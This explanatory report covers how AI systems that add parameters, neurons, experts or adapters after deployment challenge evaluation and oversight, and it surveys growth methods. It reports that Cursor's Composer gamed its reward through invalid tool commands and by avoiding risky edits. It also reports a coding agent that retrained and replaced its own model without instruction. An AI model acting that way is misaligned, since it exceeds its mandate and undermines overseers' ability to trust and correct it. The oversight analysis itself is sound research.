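# Overseeing AI systems that add their own parameters or modules after deployment

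## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to add its own parameters or modules, and does it happen yet?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers usually set these numbers before testing and releasing the network, and don't change them afterwards. Some designs, however, keep adding parameters while people are using the system. After a few months, such a network is larger than the one its developers tested, and it may be able to do things that the tested one could not.

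Structural growth means adding parameters to a network rather than changing the values of existing ones. The new parameters often come in modules, which are groups of parameters added as a unit. By late 2026, at least one widely used product was getting new weight values several times a day, but networks that start their own growth exist almost only in research.

### Parameters, training and growth

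A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes a new list to the next layer. The simplest kind of layer computes y = f(Wx), where x is the incoming list, y is the new list, W is a table of weights (a matrix) and f is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W belongs to one artificial neuron and produces one entry of y. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, stack many layers of this and more complicated kinds.

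The weights start as random numbers. A training algorithm then runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a very large number of times. Ordinary training doesn't change the shape of W, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights both before and after training.

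*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) treats a model as a collection of named tables of weights and defines an edit as replacing some tables with others of the same shape. This definition covers changing a network's weights but not growing the network, which means adding a new table (for a new layer, say) or giving an existing table more rows or columns. Adding ten neurons to the example layer above takes W from 1,000 rows to 1,010, which adds 10,000 weights to that layer. The next layer then needs extra columns to receive the new neurons' outputs.

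### Why testing assumes a frozen network

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes language models as usually being trained, frozen, evaluated, and then deployed. To freeze a model, the developer stops changing its weights and saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's structure and weights at that moment. Users then talk to that checkpoint, and nothing they type alters it. Developers also release new versions, but they train and test each one privately before swapping it in.

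A government testing institute relies on this order. It receives a model M, tests it and writes a report before M goes to the public. The report applies to the product because the public uses the same model that the institute tested. If the model learns while it serves people, they use M′ and then M″, but the report still describes M.

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. For example, experts might ask a model for increasingly sophisticated help with a biological weapon and record how much useful information it provides. The result applies to the weights that were tested and doesn't account for any added later.

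An audit is an examination of a system and its records by someone other than the team that built it. Its findings hold for the version the auditor saw. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives an awkward example: an audit establishes before release how far a model could help someone build a bioweapon. A pharmaceutical company or university laboratory then uses the model in a way that slowly adds to its abilities.

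A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that the planned safeguards are sufficient because tests show that the model cannot write working malware. Each piece of evidence comes from a particular checkpoint, so if the network changes, a premise may no longer be true.

Further learning can also erode the safety behaviour that developers train into a model, even if no one attacks it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as its other abilities, with no barrier between them. Suppose a coding assistant refuses to discuss a security flaw and users object, most of them with legitimate reasons for asking. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it will refuse less and less often.

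### Memory, changed weights and added structure

Continual learning is learning from new experience over time without retraining from scratch. The term covers very different things, which *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts into three levels by where the adaptation takes place.

At the first level, adaptation happens within a conversation. The model's responses depend on the earlier turns, so a user who corrects it once may not have to do so again in that conversation. The adaptation is lost when the session ends.

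The second level adds an external store that the system can write to and consult in later sessions. Chatbot memory features work this way, and so do the instruction files that coding agents keep for themselves. This level also includes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. The model's weights stay fixed in all these cases. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body instead.

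Only the third level involves changes to the parameters themselves, made after release in response to experience and kept from one session to the next. Pacchiardi and colleagues include here methods that modify weights, methods that train briefly on each new input ("test-time training"), and methods that modify the architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and connections. Structural growth is of the last kind. A system can combine levels, so a network that grows may also keep a notes file.

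A notes file also changes what the system does, but it differs from a change to the weights mainly because people can see the change and undo it. Someone who finds a harmful document in the store can delete it, whereas nobody can reliably remove the same material once a model has absorbed it into its weights. A store can still do damage, and Pacchiardi and colleagues rightly count it as continual learning, because safeguards can erode or the system can develop unevenly over many sessions without any change to the weights. But the system still runs the same network that the evaluators tested, and an auditor can open the file that holds whatever has accumulated around it.

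A network trained on something new tends to lose earlier abilities, often abruptly, because the new values overwrite the old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. One way to avoid it is to keep the original weights fixed and put the new learning into added ones. The most common version is the adapter, a small set of added parameters that adjusts the model's behavior. *Teaching AI to learn* likens it to a sticky note in a cookbook. An engineer can usually remove an adapter, though its weights are as unreadable as any others. Adding parameters is therefore not necessarily more dangerous than changing existing ones, and an added part that engineers can find and remove may be easier to oversee than many small changes spread through the whole network.

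### Who starts it, what it adds and whose copy it changes

Reports of "self-modifying" AI often run together cases that have little in common, and three facts about any addition do most to separate them.

One difference is who or what triggers the change. A developer may train a module and attach it by hand, or a schedule may trigger the change at set intervals or after a set amount of new data. The system may also trigger it, either when an internal measurement passes a threshold or when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) writes the change. A developer making the change has a natural point at which to stop and test it, but a schedule has one only if somebody built it in. Users can also cause a change without meaning to, as in Wilf-Townsend's example of an insurance agent whose everyday use of a learning tool gradually turns it into one that discriminates against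 clients.

The added part can be a few neurons, a column of them, an adapter, or another "expert" in a model that divides its inputs among parallel sub-networks. Its size and position limit what it can alter, and its design determines whether anyone can remove it.

The last question is whose copy changes. If one central model serves everyone, evaluators have only one changing model to test, but a bad update reaches everyone. If each customer's copy learns separately, there will soon be at least as many models as users, and testing one tells evaluators little about the others.

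### General-purpose models in late 2026

The weights of the best-known chatbots do not change as people use them. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. In February, S&P Global (2026) described frozen weights as typical of most generative AI, and in November Fan and colleagues still opened their paper by saying that a language model is trained once and frozen. No laboratory has publicly announced an exception among its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, but this does not rule out exceptions among models that companies keep for internal use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that even for public models, outsiders learn little about how often a company replaces the version they are talking to.

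People close to the field had expected faster progress. *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. But in the same article, Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, thought the most celebrated recent designs probably just made models forget a little less, and pointed out that people still had to feed them neatly prepared data.

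The large laboratories may not need weight changes at all. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom Transformer also quotes, thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any special method. Longer conversations and better stores would then be enough, and frontier models might stay at the first two levels indefinitely. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes the opposing case that learning in the weights could form new abstractions, while learning from context only recombines what the model already has. Companies also have a commercial reason to try weight changes, because a coding assistant with frozen weights lacks information about libraries released after its training and can repeat a mistake that users have corrected many times.

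### Products whose weights already change

The company Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has gone furthest in public. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), explain how the company trains it on the responses. The method is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm gives each action a numerical reward and shifts the weights towards actions that earned more. Suppose Tab ought to show a suggestion only when the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which comes to p − 0.25. Showing it therefore pays when p is above 25% and not otherwise. (The reward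 that Cursor really uses also takes account of a suggestion's length, among other things.)

The same mathematics explains why Cursor releases new versions so quickly. The rule for improving the weights works only on actions that the current version of the model took, so after each update Cursor has to put the new version in front of users to collect more data. Each round took between one and a half and two hours. The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

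Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code on a user's behalf. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. The pipeline gathers billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) from people's sessions, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all of the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The measured gains were small. In a comparison with live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

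Two faults in Composer's training show how learning from use can go wrong. The pipeline at first discarded any example in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Training therefore favoured invalid commands on tasks that Composer was likely to fail, since they spared it a bad score. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it didn't write. The rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor's engineers had not noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

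This is still the usual sequence of train, freeze, evaluate and deploy, repeated several times a day. Each checkpoint stays fixed while people use it, and the company tests each one before release. The updates change the values of the network's existing parameters without adding parameters or modules. The pace makes evaluation difficult for outsiders, because a hundred newer versions of Composer could be released during a three-week study of one. Everyone on the service gets the same updates for now, but Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which would multiply the number of models to check.

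In a smaller-scale example from factories, MVTec, a German maker of industrial vision software, added a continual-learning feature to its HALCON package in November 2025. It lets an inspection system that sorts parts into classes learn a new class on site. MVTec (2025) says that five to ten images are usually enough, and that the system can learn from them on an ordinary processor without losing the classes it knew. According to MVTec's *Newest features of HALCON 25.11*, the update can run directly on the device in the production line. A person starts the update but need not be an expert in machine vision. Whether the update counts as structural growth depends on the classifier's design. In a textbook classifier, each class has its own output neuron, so a new class means a new neuron with new weights. Other classifiers compare an image with stored examples, so adding a class is more like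 adding an entry to a file.

Added modules are common in commercial AI when people, rather than the system itself, add them. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers attach adapters to its Gemini models, Transformer reports. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service that lets customers train models on their own data with a few lines of code. Engram, a start-up, wants to go further and put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, two of its founders describe an ambition for everyone to have their own model that is always training. At its launch, according to Venture Capital Access Online, the company described a more modest system that uses training ahead of time to compress a customer's documents into a compact memory, which the model reuses for every question. This memory is hard to classify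 as either a store or a change of parameters, because it is produced by training but holds a particular set of documents.

### Experiments in which models change themselves

Some laboratory models already change their weights during use. NVIDIA's end-to-end test-time training, which S&P Global singled out as a possible route to continual learning, updates a model's weights on the text it is processing. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory module to a frozen core and updates the module's weights whenever it receives surprising input. Neither network adds parameters during use, and Google's engineers built the Titans module in from the start.

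Fan and colleagues had an open language model with 27 billion parameters edit its own weights. They gave it access to the weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a programming session with all the usual training methods blocked. The model could run itself 20 times and write new values into its weights. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems, the model withdrew its edit. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that severely damaged them. This suggests that the ability comes with scale, although four sizes of one family are weak evidence for a general rule. The edits changed existing weights but added no parameters, since every new table of weights had the same shape as the one it replaced.

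*Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), from the company doubleAI, describes the nearest thing to self-made growth. An AI agent works on another network while that network trains. The agent looks for what the network is failing to learn, writes small programs to supply it and inserts them as new "code layers". Ordinary training adjusts the rest, including how much the network relies on each insertion. In one test, a network had learned to carry out classical algorithms on inputs of certain sizes but failed at the sizes in between. Doubling the training time had not fixed this, but code layers grown during training raised accuracy at those sizes from 33% to 79%. doubleAI then let a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, act as the agent on itself. With a code layer that reads the model's own internal activity, its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71%.

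In that experiment, the model being changed designed the structure added to it. But researchers set the goal and supplied the access, and no customers were using the model as it changed. To add parts unprompted, a deployed product would also have to initiate the change. Researchers have already seen an agent do this under controlled conditions, at least for weight changes. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), a coding agent on a routine maintenance job retrained and replaced the model it ran on without being told to.

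## How does a neural network add neurons, layers or columns to itself?

Networks that add their own neurons predate modern deep learning. *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning* (Kong and Sutton, 2026) traces them to algorithms such as cascade-correlation, which dates from 1990. Cascade-correlation starts with a very simple network and adds one neuron at a time until the network performs well enough. Researchers then wanted to find the right network size for a single task. Later researchers wanted one network to learn many tasks in turn, and added neurons to try to avoid catastrophic forgetting.

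*Lifelong Learning with Dynamically Expandable Networks* (Yoon, Yang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a neuron that responds to a zebra's stripes. If the network is later trained to recognise striped T-shirts and fences, the training adjusts the neuron to suit them. The network then recognises zebras less well, because it uses the same neuron for them. The new training doesn't correct this, because the algorithm measures errors only on the new pictures.

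One remedy keeps the network's size fixed and penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. But as tasks accumulate, more weights matter to earlier tasks and fewer remain free to change. For a simplified network with such a penalty, Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026) calculated in *NORACL* that the share of new information falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of tasks so far. The share for the 100th task is therefore about a tenth of the share for the 10th. Adding neurons gives a new task some weights that no earlier task depends on.

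Every method for adding neurons to a network must specify when to add them, where to put them and what weights they start with. This section covers the starting weights first because they determine how the network behaves immediately after the addition.

### Adding a neuron without changing the output

A new neuron with random weights sends meaningless numbers to the trained neurons that receive its output. *Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning* (2026) describes the risk as feeding them "garbage". Function-preserving insertion avoids this by adding structure that initially leaves the network's outputs unchanged, usually by setting the new neuron's outgoing weights to zero.

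Take a network that computes y = 2·relu(x), where relu(x) equals x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Add a neuron with an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight v:

y = 2·relu(x) + v·relu(3x)

While v is zero, the second term is zero for every x, so the enlarged network gives the same outputs as the old one. Nobody could distinguish the two networks by testing their outputs.

We then train v alone on one example, x = 1 with a target of 5. The output is 2, so the squared error is (2 − 5)² = 9. The gradient, the rate at which the error changes with v, is 2 × (2 − 5) × 3 = −18. Training moves v against the gradient, so a step size of 0.01 raises v from 0 to 0.01 × 18 = 0.18. The output at x = 1 rises from 2 to 2 + 0.18 × 3 = 2.54, closer to the target. The output at x = 2 also rises, from 4 to 4 + 0.18 × 6 = 5.08, although the training never used x = 2.

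So the guarantee lasts only until the first training step. The old weight of 2 never changed, so freezing the old weights doesn't protect the old outputs if a new neuron feeds into them. The change also depends on the input, and for negative x the output is still zero.

If a new neuron's outgoing weight v starts at zero, its incoming weight can't also start at zero, because the gradient for v would then be zero and the neuron would never learn. *Self-Expanding Neural Networks* (Mitchell, Menzenbach and colleagues, 2023) points out that with a nonzero incoming weight, the outgoing weights soon move away from zero.

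Another way to preserve the function is to split an existing neuron. In the example, 2·relu(x) becomes relu(x) + relu(x), with the original outgoing weight divided between the two copies. Programmers usually add a little noise so that the copies can develop differently, so the function is only approximately preserved. To insert a whole layer, Mitchell and colleagues either have it pass its input through unchanged at first or route the old signal around it.

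### A new column for every task

The best-known early method for growing across tasks doesn't touch the old network at all. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, trained a network on one task, froze it, and placed a second network, called a column, beside it for the next task. Each layer of the new column receives the output of the layer below it in its own column and in all the older ones. For layer i of column k, the formula is

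h(k, i) = f( W(k, i)·h(k, i−1) + Σ U(k, j, i)·h(j, i−1) ),

where the sum runs over every earlier column j. Here h(k, i) is the layer's output, W holds the weights within the column, U holds the "lateral" weights that bring in results from column j, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts only the new column's W and U.

The lateral connections run only from old columns to new ones, so an old column computes exactly what it did before and loses nothing it learned. The new column can reuse features from old columns, such as an edge detector from an earlier game, or learn to ignore them.

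The drawback of adding columns is the size of the resulting network. Suppose every layer of every column has n neurons. Above the first layer, K columns need K tables of n² weights for the connections within columns and another K(K − 1)/2 tables for the lateral connections, which makes n²K(K + 1)/2 weights per layer. Ten columns of 100 neurons need 550,000 weights per layer, compared with 10,000 for the first column alone. The number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of tasks. Rusu and colleagues also found that each added column used less of its capacity than the one before, which means that much of this growth was unnecessary.

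The tests of the method included Atari video games. Columns trained on up to three games improved learning in 8 of 12 new games and impaired it in two. Retraining an entire older network improved learning in only five.

Someone has to signal when each new task starts and choose the right column when the network is in use. This is easy in an experiment, where the researcher knows which game is running. A deployed assistant would need another way to choose, since people's requests don't come with task labels.

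### Growing when errors stay high

Progressive networks add a full column even if the new task is nearly the same as an old one. The dynamically expandable network by Yoon and colleagues works in stages to add only as many neurons as a task needs.

When a new task arrives, the algorithm first connects a new output to the existing neurons, with a penalty that drives most of those connections to zero. It traces the remaining connections back through the layers and retrains only the neurons on those paths. If the error is still above a threshold, it adds a fixed number of neurons to every layer and trains them. A further penalty pushes the weights of unneeded neurons to zero, and the algorithm deletes those neurons.

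The algorithm then measures how far each old neuron has drifted by computing the distance between its incoming weights before and after training (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). If the distance exceeds a second threshold, the algorithm splits the neuron into two copies and trains again. The stripe neuron could then become one neuron for zebras and another for T-shirts.

Each new neuron also gets a timestamp. When the network works on its third task, it uses only the neurons that existed when it learned that task. This protects old tasks from later additions, but an old neuron that drifts by less than the threshold stays in use with its new weights. Yoon and colleagues count this as an advantage, since old tasks can benefit from later learning. However, answers on an old task can also change after someone has tested them, which can't happen with a frozen column.

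On a set of 50 animal classes, the expanding network scored 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the researchers' own version of a progressive network scored 0.65. Across three datasets, the expanding network performed about as well as a separate network for each task, with 12% to 60% of the parameters.

*Neurogenesis Deep Learning* (Draelos, Miner and colleagues, 2016) had used a different kind of error, reconstruction error, which needs no labels. Its network was an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Reconstruction error is the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one. An autoencoder trained only on the digits 1 and 7 rebuilds a 4 badly, because it has no neurons for some of the 4's features.

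The algorithm works through the network one level at a time. It counts the new images whose reconstruction error is above a threshold, and if there are too many, it adds neurons to that level. It trains the new neurons on those images while keeping the old feature detectors fixed. Then it trains the whole level on a mixture of new and old examples, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate.

The old examples can be synthetic. For each class it has learned, the program stores the average of the compressed lists and a table of how their entries vary together. It then draws random lists with the same statistics, and the network turns them into images. Draelos and colleagues call this intrinsic replay.

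The growing network started with the digits 1 and 7 and learned the others one by one. With replay, it reconstructed all ten digits slightly better than a fixed network that matched its final size and also used replay. Without replay, neither network's reconstructions improved much. In a second experiment, a network trained on digits went on to learn the letters of the alphabet. It added most of its neurons early on and needed few for the later letters, because neurons added for one letter were also useful for others.

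### Where the comparison with the brain stops

The method is named after adult neurogenesis, the birth of new neurons in a grown animal's brain. This happens in places such as the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Draelos and colleagues borrowed two observations about it, that new experiences tend to recruit the new neurons and that these neurons gradually learn what to respond to. Replay also has a counterpart in the hippocampus, which repeats patterns of activity from earlier experiences.

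The biological and artificial mechanisms have little else in common. Kazanskii (2026) notes in *FlowGenesis* that new biological neurons develop from precursor cells, whereas a program may split an existing unit. Draelos and colleagues note that their image network is more like the parts of the cortex that process the senses than like the hippocampus, and that adult mammals don't grow many new neurons in those parts. They compare the network to the visual system of a young animal.

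A more serious difference is that new neurons in the brain can cause forgetting. According to the review *Engram neurons*, new neurons form connections inside existing circuits and sometimes replace established ones, which makes earlier memories harder to retrieve. The forgetting seems to depend on this rewiring rather than on the number of neurons. Limiting the rewiring prevented forgetting, and increasing it caused more forgetting even without extra neurons. Scott, Terstege and colleagues (2021), in *Adult neurogenesis mediates forgetting of multiple types of memory in the rat*, observed the effect for several kinds of memory.

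Some of the evidence points the other way. Another review, *Memory processing by hippocampal adult-born neurons*, also reports that mice with depleted neurogenesis confused similar memories more often. *Adult neurogenesis reconciles flexibility and stability of olfactory perceptual memory* describes a computer model of the sense of smell in which new neurons stabilised memories that would otherwise have faded within a week. But biology gives no general reason to think that growth alone protects what a network has already learned. In artificial networks, engineers have to build in that protection through frozen weights, penalties and replay.

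### Estimating what a new neuron would be worth

A high error doesn't prove that a network is too small. It may only need more training. Mitchell and colleagues therefore estimate how much a proposed neuron or layer would help before adding it. Their score for a network is

η = gᵀF⁻¹g.

The list g contains the gradient for every weight, which is how quickly the error would fall as that weight changed. The table F, called the Fisher matrix, describes how strongly each weight affects the outputs and how much the effects of different weights overlap. Half of η is roughly the reduction in error that the current weights could still achieve. F⁻¹ keeps the score from counting the same improvement twice. Without it, a copy of a weight with a large gradient would look as valuable as the original, although it would add nothing new.

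The algorithm computes how much η would rise for many candidate neurons, at different places and with different incoming weights, and selects the one that raises it most. It adds this neuron only if the rise is large both in absolute terms and relative to the current value. The rise in η therefore determines when the network grows, where it grows, and which incoming weights the new neuron starts with. The outgoing weights start at zero, so adding the neuron doesn't change the network's output at first.

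Mitchell and colleagues also proved a limit on the number of additions in a single round of growth, though a network can go through any number of rounds. If each addition must raise the score by a fraction τ and by at least α, and the score can't exceed λ, the number of additions is below 1 + (ln λ − ln α)/ln(1 + τ). For example, if each addition must double the score (τ = 1) and α is a thousandth of λ, there can be at most ten. On handwritten digits, the network grew from 10 neurons to between 50 and 60 and classified more than 97% correctly.

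*Neuron-Level Architecture Growth* (2026) describes a related procedure for networks that interpret brain recordings. Every five passes through the training data, the program works out which new neurons would best correct the remaining errors. It then tries them at different strengths, usually on data reserved for this test, and discards them if the best strength is zero. A long training run includes 39 opportunities to grow, but the network may not grow at any of them. An overseer would know when to check for growth because the schedule is fixed, but whether growth happens depends on the test results.

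### Triggers inside the network

Much of the work since 2025 has looked for triggers in the activity of single layers, neurons or connections. These triggers work without anyone marking the start of a new task, so they are better suited to a system in everyday use. In *SoftModel* (2026), the same signal determines both when to add new parts and whether they go alongside existing ones or inside them.

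NORACL, the method of Raghunathan and colleagues, grows a layer only when two conditions hold at once. First, nearly all of the layer's neurons must have activity patterns that are independent of one another, because a layer with many duplicate neurons still has room. Second, most of the layer's weights must be too important to overwrite, based on a comparison of their importance with a running average from past tasks.

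The first signal also sets the number of new neurons. The program adds M(φ − γφ₀) neurons, where M is the layer's current size, φ is the current independent share, φ₀ is the share at the end of the previous task, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. A layer of 100 neurons with φ = 0.95, φ₀ = 1 and γ = 0.9 would gain five. When Raghunathan and colleagues used the first signal alone, the networks ended with about 150,000 more parameters on average and were slightly less accurate.

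Raghunathan and colleagues tested NORACL on ten versions of a digit-recognition task, each with its pixels shuffled differently. It averaged 79.4% accuracy with about 49,000 parameters, while a fixed network with 55,000 reached 73.3%. On rotated digits, where the tasks have more in common, the two performed about equally. On 50 shuffled versions, NORACL ended at about 48%. That beat a fixed network of the same final size, but it is a poor result for a system meant to keep its abilities, and the researchers expect that a large fixed network would have done better.

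*Self-Motivated Growing Neural Network for Adaptive Architecture via Local Structural Plasticity* (Jia and Zhou, 2025) looks at single connections instead. If training keeps pushing a weight up and down without settling, the program adds a neuron on a second path beside that connection. The new path starts with small weights so it barely changes the output. On three simulated control problems, such as balancing a pole, the growing networks mostly matched or beat fixed ones, though a larger fixed network did slightly better on the hardest problem. Each network learned only one problem, so the experiment didn't test forgetting.

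Kazanskii's FlowGenesis measures each neuron's flux, which is how much its average activity changes from one batch of examples to the next. It splits neurons whose flux stays high and deletes those with low flux and little activity. On a clothing-recognition task, networks that started with 20 to 160 neurons averaged between 51 and 62 neurons by the end. Kazanskii also combined the rule with frozen columns and matched the accuracy of fixed-width progressive networks while using fewer parameters.

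His control experiments give little evidence that flux identifies the neurons that would benefit most from splitting. Among neurons that had passed the flux threshold, splitting those with the lowest flux worked nearly as well as splitting those with the highest (86.6% accuracy against 87.0%). Splitting neurons chosen at random, without any threshold, gave the best accuracy (87.9%), but the networks ended with about 141 neurons instead of 57. The threshold therefore seems to keep networks small.

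### What happens after many additions

Freezing old neurons preserves what they have learned, but it can make later learning harder. Kong and Sutton compared two networks that each gained one neuron per task over a long series of shuffled-pixel tasks. In one, a neuron's incoming weights were frozen once the next neuron was added, while in the other every weight stayed trainable. The network with frozen neurons became worse at learning new tasks, probably because it accumulated features that were no longer relevant, while the fully trainable one kept learning well.

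This doesn't refute progressive networks, which give every task a whole column of new neurons. Kong and Sutton also scored the networks only on the task they were learning at the time, so the trainable network may have forgotten much of what it learned earlier. Still, their result shows that freezing old weights, the safest choice for old abilities, can be bad for new ones, so a company that wants its product to keep learning would have a reason to unfreeze them.

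Networks that only grow also become very large. When Jia and Zhou turned off the deletion of weak connections, their pole-balancing network ended with 6,128 parameters instead of 84, and their simulated moon-landing network ended with 16,707 instead of 140. Both scored about the same as they did with deletion. Kong and Sutton found that deleting apparently inactive neurons at the start of each task made the network's size level off while it kept learning. Most recent methods therefore both add and remove neurons.

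Jin and Li (2026) come closest to studying a deployed product in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*. They trained a network on five kinds of images, then simulated its release into a narrower setting where two kinds were common, one was rare and two never appeared again. At release, they turned on a rule for adding and deleting neurons while ordinary training continued.

Every 100 training updates, the rule divides the same total number of points among the neurons in each layer. A neuron's share depends on how active it is, how heavily the neurons above it rely on its output, and how large those neurons' own shares are. The program splits a neuron in two when the running average of its share is high, and deletes it when that average falls too low. The calculation never uses the correct answers or the network's errors. Jin and Li also train new neurons faster than old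 ones at first, citing a 2026 finding by Lillo and Cheney that newly added neurons are often active but receive very little of the signal that drives learning.

The results depended on the training algorithm. With Adam, a widely used one, a network on a small budget ended about one percentage point more accurate on the common images than an ordinary network, using 24% of the computation. With plain gradient descent, it matched the ordinary network on the common images using 31% of the computation, but was five points less accurate on the rare ones. The size of the budget was critical, because when Jin and Li set it equal to the original width of the layers, the network grew in every run until it hit the storage limit. All the networks were small, with three hidden layers and simple grey images as input, and nobody has shown that the rule works in a large language model.

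Before switching the rule on, Jin and Li silenced the neurons one at a time to find which ones the network needed for the common images. In the networks they examined, trained with Adam, about 70% of those neurons were gone by the end. Yet accuracy on the common images had risen slightly, and the network was still small, its neuron count having barely changed since early in the deployment. A monitor that tracked only accuracy and size would not have detected that most of the neurons responsible for the network's main job were new.

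## How does a language model gain new experts, adapters or generated weights?

Researchers have mostly tested neuron-by-neuron growth on small networks. Language models have billions of parameters, and people usually enlarge them by adding a whole module, either an expert or an adapter. They may train the module at length before attaching it, or have a second network produce it in less than a second while the model is in use.

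### How a router divides the work

In an ordinary language model, every token goes through the same block of weights in each layer. A mixture of experts has several such blocks side by side (the experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer computes

y = Σ pᵢ·Eᵢ(x),

where x is the list of numbers that represents the token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and pᵢ is that expert's share of the result. The sum covers only the k experts with the highest shares.

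The router is a small table of weights with one row per expert. Multiplying row i by x gives expert i's score, sᵢ. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ).

To add an expert, engineers first create it by giving it random weights, copying an existing expert or training it separately. They then add a row to the router so that the new expert gets a score. Finally, they train the new parts, sometimes along with old ones. The model takes up more memory but needs about the same amount of computation per token, because each token still goes through only k experts.

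Like a new neuron, a new expert can change the results for old inputs even if every old weight stays frozen. Suppose expert 1 scores 2 and expert 2 scores 1 on some token, which gives them shares of 0.73 and 0.27. If engineers then add expert 3, which scores 1.5, the shares become 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. If the three experts' outputs for one entry of y are 10, 0 and 4, that entry falls from 7.3 to 6.3.

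Using fewer experts per token limits this effect but doesn't remove it. If the layer uses only the top expert, expert 1 still processes the token unless expert 3's score exceeds 2. Some designs still multiply the top expert's output by its share among all the experts, so the entry falls from 7.3 to 5.1 even though expert 1 is still the top expert. If the layer uses the top two, expert 3 replaces expert 2 once its score exceeds 1.

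Copying an expert can also change the output. If engineers duplicate expert 1 and its router row, the scores are 2, 1 and 2. In a layer that uses the top two experts, the router selects both copies and leaves out expert 2. In a layer that uses every expert, the copies' combined share is 0.84, up from 0.73 for expert 1 alone. Subtracting ln 2 (about 0.69) from both copies' scores would restore the old shares in that layer and make the insertion function-preserving.

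### Experts added during training

The simplest approach is to add experts on a schedule. *Dynamic Mixture of Experts Against Severe Distribution Shifts* (Kim, 2025) divided a collection of images into ten parts. Every 50,000 steps, it added one part to the training data and new experts to the network. Kim compared this with three older methods. Net2WiderNet adds neurons to existing layers, progressive networks add columns, and plasticity injection freezes the current parameters and adds new ones without changing the output at that moment. All the networks ended with similar numbers of active parameters.

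When Kim added two or four experts at a time, the network stayed about as accurate as at the start, while the older methods and a network of fixed size steadily lost accuracy and ended up below it. But Kim measured accuracy on the training images, and earlier images stayed in the training data throughout, so the experiment tested whether a network can keep learning, not whether it remembers what it learned earlier. For simplicity, Kim also didn't try to keep the network's outputs the same when adding experts, so they could jump with each addition.

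In a second experiment, a network learning to play a video game gained an extra expert in each mixture layer halfway through a billion steps. It did better than a network that had all the experts from the start. In one game that Kim examined, the router switched to the new expert as soon as the player entered a dungeon. Neither experiment involved a language model.

Park and Park (2025), in *How Many Experts Are Enough?*, add an expert only when an existing one appears overloaded. Their program looks for a statistically unusual rise in the size of the expert's gradient, which means that training is pushing hard to change the expert. It also checks whether the gradient is almost perpendicular to the expert's current weights, which Park and Park interpret as a need for a different role. To add an expert, the program clones the overloaded one and its router entry. The clone receives the full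 update, while the original receives only the part that aligns with its existing weights.

The program later switches off an added expert to check whether the error rises, and deletes the expert if it doesn't. On artificial language data, five runs ended with an average of 12.4 experts, close to the point where adding more stopped being worthwhile. The network adds experts only in the first 10% of training, so a tester would receive a network of fixed size.

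Park and Park's router selects experts in order of share, largest first, until their total reaches a threshold, so the number of experts can vary. With a threshold of 0.7, the token in the earlier example would at first need only expert 1, whose share is 0.73. After expert 3 is added, expert 1's share falls to 0.51, so the token goes through both experts, although expert 1 still has the highest score.

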